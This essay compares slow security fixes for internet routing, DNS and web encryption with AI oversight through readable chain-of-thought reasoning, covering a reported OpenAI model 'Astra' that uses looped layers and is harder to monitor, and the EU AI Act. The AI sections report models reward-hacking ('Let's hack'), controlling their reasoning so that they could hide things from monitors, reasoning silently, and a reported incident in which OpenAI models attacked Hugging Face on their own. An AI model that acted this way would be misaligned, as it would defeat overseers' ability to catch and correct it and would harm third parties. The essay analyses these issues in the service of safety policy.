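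According to the textbook, OSI was crushed. Universities were already using TCP/IP widely when OSI's protocols appeared, and some companies had begun selling TCP/IP products. These companies didn't want to support a second set of protocols until they had to, so each waited for the others to go first.

Clark's theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because nobody announces when the research has settled. It also fits awkwardly with the Defense Department making TCP/IP a standard in 1980, when the research was far from over. But TCP/IP's engineers could test each change on a working network, and they had few people to satisfy. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) quotes an exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's argument that OSI's process was in an important sense more open, while the internet's designers had to satisfy only the Defense Department.

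Russell mostly blames that openness, since any interested party could join the committees, including IBM, which had reasons to slow them down. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's history, calls it fairly accurate but thinks it overstates the role of the committees and understates that of TCP/IP's head start, since early users attracted later ones. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which built what customers were asking for. Price also mattered, because the TCP/IP standards were free, while ISO charged for paper copies of its own.

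Maathuis and Smit use Liebowitz and Margolis's test to try to determine whether TCP/IP won through quality or a head start. They looked at what experts were writing in trade magazines while buyers were still choosing. Reviewers preferred OSI's file transfer and expected more from its security, but they found TCP/IP faster, cheaper and, above all, available. Maathuis and Smit conclude that buyers did not knowingly pass over a better product, but admit that some reviewers may have counted TCP/IP's popularity in its favour. If so, the reviews partly reflect its head start.

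The market was probably still open when the mandate took effect. Maathuis and Smit cite an estimate that in 1991 TCP/IP carried 18% of the traffic on multinational companies' networks and OSI carried 4%, so most of it used neither. This suggests that a lack of good OSI products hurt OSI more than lock-in did. Congress's limits on car exhaust had also required something nobody could yet supply, but a carmaker that missed the limits couldn't sell its cars, while a company without OSI products could keep selling TCP/IP, even to the government.

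OSI had one more chance in 1992, when the internet was running short of addresses and its governing board proposed replacing IP with an OSI protocol. Engineers revolted, which Russell attributes to their prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013, in *OSI*), who sat on the internet's engineering steering group at the time, disputes this. Crocker thinks the protocol had a reasonable chance, and that the engineers were angry because the board had chosen it before they finished comparing the candidates. The engineers designed their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, and by 2013 it carried about 1% of internet traffic.

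### The problem engineers loved to ignore

At the meeting where the engineers revolted, Clark's *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992) called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant" and warned about another one. One slide read, "Security is the problem we love to ignore." Clark summarized the existing plan as leaving security to the computers at each end of a connection, then "Pray".

Choosing OSI would not necessarily have fixed this. Its designers had published a security architecture in 1989, but the security section of the 1991 federal version was optional, and NIST described it as a placeholder for later specifications.

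The internet's designers could hardly have built in today's protections at the start, because those protections depend on public-key cryptography. The holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Academics invented this method in the mid-1970s, after Cerf and Kahn had published their design. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), the National Security Agency then tried to stop federal funding for such research and used arms-export rules to limit its spread.

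The early 1990s were a better opportunity to secure the internet. The cryptography existed, engineers knew about the danger, and the internet connected only about 200,000 computers in 1990. But few criminals were exploiting the weaknesses yet, and the engineers had an address shortage to deal with. Clark described the difficulty as "assigning the correct degree of fear to distant elephants".

### Routes that anyone could claim

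The internet consists of about 74,000 independently run networks, according to a 2024 White House report covered in Government Technology's *White House Releases Plans for Safer Internet Routing*. They find routes to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass this on. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. BGP originally had no way to check whether a network was entitled to the addresses it announced.

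The Pakistani government had ordered internet providers to block YouTube, and on 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses and discarding the traffic that arrived. The company intended the route only for users inside Pakistan, but the announcement leaked to its Hong Kong carrier, PCCW, which passed it to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, but when two routes cover the same address, routers use the one for the smaller block. Within minutes, much of the world's YouTube traffic was going to Pakistan and being discarded.

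About 80 minutes later YouTube began announcing equally small blocks, and then smaller ones, to get its traffic back. PCCW stopped passing on the false route after a little over two hours. The false route was apparently an accident, but attackers have announced false routes deliberately to intercept data, as ITPro's *White House outlines plans to finally secure the border gateway protocol* explains.

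The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) addresses this weakness. The regional registries that hand out internet addresses certify who holds each block of addresses. The holder signs a record naming the network that may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that network may announce. Other networks can then reject any announcement that contradicts the record. If YouTube had signed such a record and PCCW had been checking, the false route would not have spread beyond Pakistan's own carrier.

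Registries began offering the records in 2011. The system works only if address holders sign records and other networks check them, so for years neither group had much reason to start. Adoption picked up around 2019 and 2020, when some of the largest carriers, including AT&T, began rejecting routes that contradicted the records. Small networks that buy their connections from those carriers got some protection without doing anything. In May 2024, more than half of routes for IPv4, the older and still common type of address, had valid records for the first time.

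RPKI checks the network listed at the end of a route but not the path leading to it, so an attacker can still forge a path that appears to lead to the rightful network.

Government urging has worked slowly at best. In 2002 a White House plan called for better security in BGP and the internet's naming system, as The Register's *Experts say White House protocol upgrade advice is serious* (2002) reported. In its 2024 report, the White House was still asking network operators to publish signed records. According to MeriTalk, the report also recommended putting routing security into federal contracts. This would use the government's purchasing power, as the Defense Department had tried to do with the Orange Book.

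### Signed names that few people sign

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address. In the original design, a computer asking for an address accepted the first reply that seemed to match its question. An attacker whose forged reply arrived first could send visitors to another machine. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to do this quickly and on a large scale.

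DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system. The owner of example.com signs its address records, the operator of .com vouches for the owner's key, and the operators of the system's root vouch for .com. A computer that trusts the root's key can check the whole chain. Engineers published the first specification in 1997 and a heavily revised one in 2005, and the root's operators began signing in July 2010.

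By the mid-2020s, only about 4 or 5% of .com names had DNSSEC signatures, and roughly a third of internet users relied on lookup services that checked them. Owners who sign their names therefore do extra work that protects only some of their visitors. A mistake can also cut those visitors off, because a lookup service that finds a bad signature treats the site as unreachable. In 2021 Slack, a workplace messaging company, cut off some of its users for about a day while trying to turn DNSSEC on.

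*Into the Future with the Internet Vendor Task Force*, a network engineer's complaint about internet standards, attributes the "long and painful" history of DNSSEC partly to a gap between the people who design protocols and the people who run networks. This explanation is plausible, but engineers spread encryption across the web with the same institutions and habits.

### How encryption spread across the web

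Web encryption, or HTTPS, scrambles the traffic between a browser and a website. It also proves the site's identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given name. Netscape built an early version of HTTPS into its browser in the mid-1990s, when the web was starting to attract a mass audience.

American export controls on encryption predated the web and held back its security. Companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad, so they built in a deliberately weak "export-grade" option. Vermeer reports that the rules also slowed the use of encryption within the United States. The government dropped most of them within a few years of a critical 1996 report from the National Academies, but much software kept the weak option long afterwards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force some connections to use it.

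Even without the export rules, most sites didn't use encryption, because certificates usually cost money and someone had to install and renew each one by hand. According to Google, Chrome users loaded between 30 and 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015, depending on their operating system. By about 2020 the share was between 95 and 99%, and it has stayed near there since.

Two changes made by outsiders explain much of this. In December 2015 a non-profit called Let's Encrypt opened to the public, offering free certificates that software could request, install and renew automatically. Browser makers then began penalising sites without encryption. In January 2017 Chrome started marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. It could do this because so many sites had already switched that people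 would not see the warning on most pages and learn to ignore it.

Other factors also encouraged websites to adopt HTTPS. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had made mass surveillance a public issue, and from 2014 Google's search engine slightly favoured encrypted sites. It is hard to say how much each contributed. But HTTPS had been available for two decades by 2015, so a lack of technology can't have been holding back adoption.

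A site that adopted HTTPS also didn't have to wait for anyone else. Browsers already supported encryption, so its visitors were better protected from the first day. HTTPS probably weakened the case for DNSSEC too, because a forged address usually leads to a machine without the right certificate, and the browser warns the visitor.

That protection depends on the layers below it. Before issuing a certificate, an issuer usually checks over the internet that the applicant controls the domain. In February 2022 attackers diverted traffic bound for a server belonging to the South Korean company Kakao, obtained a valid certificate while controlling that traffic, and used it to steal about $2 million in cryptocurrency. Since 2025 issuers have had to run their checks from several places around the world, so that diverting traffic in one region is less likely to fool them. This requirement fixes a weakness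 in an earlier fix, and it would matter much less if the routes were secure.

### When a late repair can work

| Control | Available from | Adoption | What an adopter needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPKI | 2011 | Half of IPv4 routes (May 2024) | Other networks must reject false routes |
| DNSSEC | 2010, when the root was signed | About 4–5% of .com names (mid-2020s) | Lookup services must check signatures |
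| HTTPS | Mid-1990s | 95–99% of pages loaded in Chrome (about 2020) | Nothing, since browsers already support it |

The percentages measure different things, so only the broad differences are meaningful. The most important condition seems to be that an adopter benefits immediately. This helps explain why HTTPS was so much more widely adopted than DNSSEC, but not why HTTPS was uncommon until 2015, since sites could have had the same benefit in 2005. Wide adoption also required the cost to fall nearly to zero and mistakes to become rare enough for small organisations to risk using HTTPS, and automation achieved both.

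Security measures also spread more easily when a few organisations can penalise those who refuse to adopt them. Browser makers could penalise websites, and large carriers could penalise networks that announced false routes, though less thoroughly. Nobody with comparable power has done this for DNSSEC. The drawback of relying on such organisations is that a handful of companies decide what counts as secure for everyone else.

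All three repairs could also run alongside the old system. A site could turn on HTTPS while other sites stayed unencrypted, and a network could sign its routes without breaking anyone's connection. ARPA managed a complete replacement in 1983, but only because it ran the network and could cut off anyone who refused to switch.

HTTPS was also partly an early control. Websites adopted it late, but browser makers had built in support for it 20 years earlier, with little effort, before anyone knew how much the web would need it.

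## Readable AI reasoning and the move to looped models

AI companies acquired one of their main oversight tools almost by accident, whereas browser makers deliberately built in encryption long before most websites used it. In late 2024, AI companies began releasing language models that work through hard problems in writing before they answer, because this improves the answers. The models mostly wrote in plain English, so people could read the reasoning and look for signs of trouble.

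OpenAI came to rely heavily on its models' readable reasoning for oversight. In September 2026, a news outlet reported that the company had built its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, partly on a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything. This episode is the most direct test of whether an oversight tool can influence AI architecture.

### Reading a model's working

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. To monitor it, a company usually has a second language model read it and flag anything suspicious, so that software can block an action or a person can investigate. The text can be surprisingly explicit about misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in how developers scored them.

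This openness depends on how developers train the models. They mostly reward correct final answers and ignore the reasoning, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If they punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing it down and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade chains of thought during this kind of training, but it has admitted grading them by accident for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear harm to *monitorability* (how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and other evidence), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

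### Why a transformer has to write things down

Careful training would not be enough if models could do all their reasoning silently. Almost all leading language models are transformers, and an ordinary transformer can't do that.

A transformer handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each new token, it passes a list of numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers. A layer can also use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. But a result from a higher layer can get back to a lower one only by being written out as a token and read in again at the bottom of the stack.

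Suppose a model has 64 layers. However long its input, it can do at most 64 layers of computation in a row before it has to write a token. By writing 500 tokens of reasoning, it can do 500 × 64 = 32,000 layers of computation in sequence, but the reasoning has to pass through text at least once every 64 layers.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually understand the chain of thought because models learn to write from human writing, though further training could make it drift away from ordinary language. The working-memory argument doesn't cover easier tasks, where a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and that tendency could disappear. Even on a hard task, a model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest inside its layers.

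### A warning from rival laboratories

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. The group included people from the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). One member was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

They warned that readable reasoning was fragile and that new architectures were one of the threats to it. Researchers had already built experimental models that could do longer stretches of reasoning in their internal numbers, a process specialists call latent reasoning. Such models might not need to write down any of their thoughts.

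The group asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer whose new architecture lacked readable reasoning might consider whether to go ahead, and would then record the decision in the model's system card, the document in which a company reports its safety tests. The request was mild, since it set no minimum score or limit on latent reasoning and nobody could enforce it. The group also thought a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting if supervising a model's reasoning directly made the model behave much better.

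Reasoning models were already in wide use by then, but no leading company was known to be using latent reasoning, so the warning about architecture came early.

### What OpenAI measured

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which reports measurements from 13 evaluations that the company built across 24 test environments. In some, researchers changed a task slightly and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the model's answer. In others, experts listed the valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to work out which steps the model had taken. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

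A monitor that flagged everything would catch every case of cheating, so OpenAI needed a score that also penalised false alarms. Its full paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, multiplies the share of cheating cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears, which gives a monitor that flags everything a score of zero. A monitor that caught 90% of the cheating and cleared 80% of the honest work would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

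In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. Monitors were weaker on some tests, including one for detecting when a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI also checked whether training reduced monitorability by tracking two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, and often only slightly less capable, but it took more computing power to run. OpenAI called these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some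 of the differences may be due to chance.

For a few months the tool looked fairly secure. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which meant they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code so that other developers could run the same tests (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

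### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, uses the same layers more than once for each token. For example, a looped model with 32 layers might pass a token's numbers through all 32, as an ordinary model would, then feed the result back into the first layer and run all 32 again before choosing the next token.

The numbers have now gone through 32 × 2 = 64 layers in sequence, as they would in an ordinary 64-layer model, but the looped model stores only 32. Designers often loop just a block in the middle of the stack and run the layers before and after it once.

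The best-known published examples are small. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues released a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine what the layers do). It has two layers at the start, a looped block of four, and two layers at the end. The number of loops varied during training and averaged 32. In tests the model could use 64 loops, although it had rarely run that many in training. Later that year Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released Ouro, a family of models that run their whole stack of layers four times.

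| Model | Calculation | Layers in sequence for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 64 × 1 | 64 |
| Looped, 32 layers run twice | 32 × 2 | 64 |
| Smaller Ouro model, 24 layers run four times | 24 × 4 | 96 |
| Geiping's model with 32 loops | 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 | 132 |
| Geiping's model with 64 loops | 2 + (4 × 64) + 2 | 260 |

The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters, and on many benchmarks it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. This saves a lot of memory but much less computation, because running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 10 billion once. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% in computing power. Neither Ouro nor Geiping's model comes close to that per token. A company might still save a lot if looping lets its model write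 fewer reasoning tokens, or if the model loops less on easy tokens.

Kahn mentions another commercial attraction of looped models. Rivals can train their own models by copying a stronger model's written reasoning, but not if that model doesn't write its reasoning down.

### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was using recurrent depth in Astra. Its anonymous source said the technique improved the model but made its thinking harder to monitor. According to the article, OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

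Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had just helped investigate an incident in July in which several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

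Pachocki replied within hours, saying that the report was confused and could set off a race to build models nobody can monitor. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this was reassuring because GPT-4 couldn't get far with a hard problem without writing things down. If Astra can go at most twice as deep in one step, it still has to write down much of its reasoning.

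If GPT-4 hypothetically had 100 layers, Astra could use up to 200 in sequence. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders couldn't calculate Astra's maximum or check the ratio. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to Pachocki's post.

Some critics changed their minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but after Pachocki's reply he called the architecture "less bad than I assumed". The researcher xuan had argued from the beginning that people were overreacting, because looped transformers had existed for years and a few loops had much the same effect as adding more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* similarly argues that a 32-layer model run twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, and may be slightly easier, because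 repeating the same layers limits what the model can compute.

I find no good reply to that argument as far as it goes.

The remaining worry is how easily the depth could grow. To make an ordinary model twice as deep, a company has to build and train twice as many layers. Geiping's results suggest that with a looped model, it can do most of the training at a low loop count and raise the count later with little extra work. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, warned that OpenAI would be able to increase the recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked for an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

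Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thought the panic rested on a false claim and showed why independent experts should audit AI companies. People were arguing on social media about an architecture that almost none of them had seen. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, agreed about the audits but replied that until they exist, people have public argument instead.

### Why Astra was harder to monitor

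OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, reported that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. Astra wrote less reasoning and was much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, it followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with that much control over its reasoning could also leave out things that a monitor is looking for.

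The loss was only partial. The monitors OpenAI used read actions as well as reasoning, and its researchers said the monitors remained reliable. When a task was too hard for Astra to do without written reasoning, the model didn't seem able to hide that reasoning from them. But the range of tasks it could do without written reasoning had grown. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on AISI's December findings, says Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any steps, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. In September AISI had warned that an earlier estimate for Astra might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

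OpenAI's researchers said the decline came mainly from a jump in intelligence rather than from the loops. Pachocki gave several causes: models were getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, better initial training let them do more without writing, and they mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that greater capability can explain the whole drop, because it was larger than past trends would predict. It also points out that a mistake in training would be better news, since OpenAI could reverse that more easily than it could give up intelligence.

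OpenAI published more evidence on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-authored. The researchers studied two indirect signs of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the contents of its chain of thought. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicts ordinary text more accurately after its initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

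These results support both the critics' claim that architecture can matter and Pachocki's claim that monitorability would decline even without a change in architecture. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and asks every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without writing out their reasoning.

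This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to preserve monitoring by avoiding loops. A language model's initial training aims mainly to make it better at predicting text, and no developer is likely to give up that goal.

### Counting hidden steps

A standard for architecture needs a measurable quantity. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *opaque serial depth*, the number of sequential computing steps a model can take without writing anything readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a specific measure of it and treats that measure as a proxy for how much unwritten reasoning a model can do.

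Counting layers and loops gives a rough measure, as in the table above, but it can miss some hidden paths. Transformers save some of their internal results for each token so that later tokens can use them. In some looped designs, the early layers working on a new token could read results that the final loop saved for previous tokens. Information would then return from the top of the stack to the bottom without passing through text. A model with 64 layers in sequence for each token could in principle build a hidden chain of 32,000 layers over 500 tokens, even if it looped only twice. A sound measure therefore has to follow the longest path through the whole computation.

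A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommended that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would cover even prototypes that are never released, partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily at the prototype stage.

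Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They might not need to see the architecture, since staff interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough. Redwood Research also suggests expressing depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, since anyone can download such a model's internal numbers. This would fix the main weakness of Pachocki's statement, which compared Astra with a model that outsiders can't inspect.

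Better initial training can improve a model's silent reasoning without adding layers, so measuring depth alone would miss the improvement. The proposal therefore includes a second measure, which compares a model's gains without a chain of thought with its overall gains. A new method that improves silent reasoning disproportionately is a warning sign. Companies would also let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability, and would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and how they trade performance against monitorability.

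Companies would have to reveal some commercially valuable information, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Existing arrangements are looser. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, but it didn't specify the limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the European Union's code of practice, companies file the kind of reports that Pachocki and others requested in 2025 with a regulator.

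### Other ways to watch a model

AISI had examined what overseers would have left if they could no longer rely on readable reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It looked at five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal workings, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. It found that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

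Taylor's summary lists more than twenty ways this could happen. For instance, models might recognise tests and behave differently in them, or store memories as numbers instead of text. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, but works best when harmful actions are easy to recognise. Tools that read a model's internal numbers are promising, and companies already use some simple ones, but the more ambitious ones aren't ready to replace the chain of thought.

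The report recommended that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible while investing in alternatives. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they were tracking had weakened, some faster than they had expected.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't get practice at fooling one. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. The researchers had produced those problems deliberately, so we don't yet know whether the method would work as well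 on a model like Astra.

### Did monitoring shape the design?

OpenAI used looping in a leading model, but the need to monitor the model's reasoning probably limited how far it took the technique. The Information reported that OpenAI was restricting looping before critics had a chance to object, which suggests that the restraint wasn't just a response to bad publicity. There may have been other reasons, since more loops make each token slower to produce, and xuan thought models with very many loops would be difficult to train. OpenAI hasn't said how deep Astra would have been if its reasoning hadn't needed to be readable.

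The influence on training is easier to see. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought, reports its own violations, and forgoes whatever it might gain from supervising the reasoning directly. No law requires this, but OpenAI does it because it uses readable reasoning itself. A company that keeps its models readable can investigate its own failures straight away, just as a website that adopted HTTPS immediately protected its visitors.

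That incentive may not be strong enough. Readable reasoning also benefits everyone outside the company, but a company has little reason to count those benefits when deciding how much readability to give up for speed or lower cost. If deep looping turns out to work much better, a developer that holds back could lose customers to one that doesn't. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was more hopeful, arguing that agreeing on limits should be in everyone's interest because nobody wants very capable models that can do serious harm undetected.

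The choice could also become harder to reverse. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, expects that if models learn to reason privately for long periods, they may develop concepts that people don't understand, and that companies would then have to give up a lot to return to natural language. For now, they would give up comparatively little, since Astra still does most of its hard reasoning in text.

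### Could readable text become the wrong standard?

Protecting the chain of thought might hold back a design that is easier to oversee by other means. A strict cap on opaque serial depth would work much like a design standard, since it would rule out deep models even if people could inspect them well. American nuclear rules were written around the hazards of light-water reactors and caused a similar problem for other reactor designs.

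A looped model has fewer distinct layers to study, which might help an inspector. But nobody has shown that this makes its reasoning easier to read from the inside, and AISI's assessment suggests that tools for that are some way from replacing written reasoning. Slowing the move to deep looped models therefore seems to sacrifice little oversight today, though it may reduce performance. The loss of oversight could grow quickly if the tools improve.

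Korbak and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they warned that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form could hinder better safety methods. Redwood Research's proposal allows for such methods because each company would state in advance what evidence would convince it that a deeper architecture doesn't reduce monitorability. A developer could then use test results, rather than the number of layers, to justify a new design. Mallen thinks that excellent tests of monitorability might be enough to settle such cases, but that they don't exist yet and look very difficult to build.

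## The EU AI Act: a law drafted before general-purpose models spread

Lawmakers need measurable quantities too, because a law has to specify which duties apply to which AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by the purpose their makers intended. After ChatGPT brought general-purpose models to a mass audience, legislators added a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but some of its main duties won't apply until 2028.

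### Duties that depend on intended use

The European Commission based its draft on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for and checks that it meets the legal requirements for that kind of product before selling it. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban a few uses, place the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, require chatbots to make clear that they were machines, and leave most uses alone. Notaries of Europe's *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists exam marking and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

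Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It had to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The draft stated these requirements as general performance standards and left European standards bodies to fill in the technical detail, including tests for compliance that nobody had yet written.

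This approach suits a program that only marks exams. Its provider can test it on real exam papers to see whether it marks some groups of pupils unfairly. A general-purpose language model might mark exams, write advertisements or fix software, and its developer could avoid the duties by saying that it intended none of the high-risk uses. According to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), another company that changed a system's intended purpose could become its provider under the draft. A small firm that turned a language model into an exam marker might therefore have to vouch for training data it had never seen. Legislators could have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, but developers would then have had to test each model for every use on the list. Developers of unusual reactors had a similar problem with rules written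 for light-water reactors.

General-purpose models already existed when the Commission published its draft. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, but few people outside the industry had used it.

### A separate chapter for general-purpose models

EU governments noticed the draft Act's gap on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released. Slovenia, which was chairing their talks, proposed an article on these systems in November 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later the governments adopted a common position that would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems.

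ChatGPT made the question much more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of "foundation models". In November France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed in December on a separate chapter with two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

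The 2021 draft assumed the wrong kind of product, but correcting it was fairly easy because no company had to comply with it yet. The slow pace of EU lawmaking helped, because if the Act had passed in early 2022, legislators would have had to reopen a finished law.

### How to count training operations

Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a shortcut for estimating the total:

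training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The same calculation for a smaller version, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, gives about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

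Companies can also estimate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds each one runs, its top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed would perform just over 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts either method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

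The legal threshold applies to any architecture, but the shortcut assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter once for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Counting only those in use gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is well below the threshold and a better estimate of the actual work. A looped transformer that runs all its layers four times performs about four times as many operations as the shortcut predicts.

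A company must make its estimate before the main training run starts. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it exists, which would be impossible if the rule relied on testing the finished model's capabilities.

### Capability that the count misses

The negotiators chose the threshold in 2023, when developers improved models mainly by using more computation in training. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force. The computation that such a model uses to reason before it answers doesn't count towards the threshold.

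*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computation to answer a question improves performance about as much as multiplying training computation by 10^0.7, or roughly five. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 times the usual computation on a hard problem. Those four tenfold increases are equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^2.8 (4 × 0.7 = 2.8). The model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, about 60 times the threshold.

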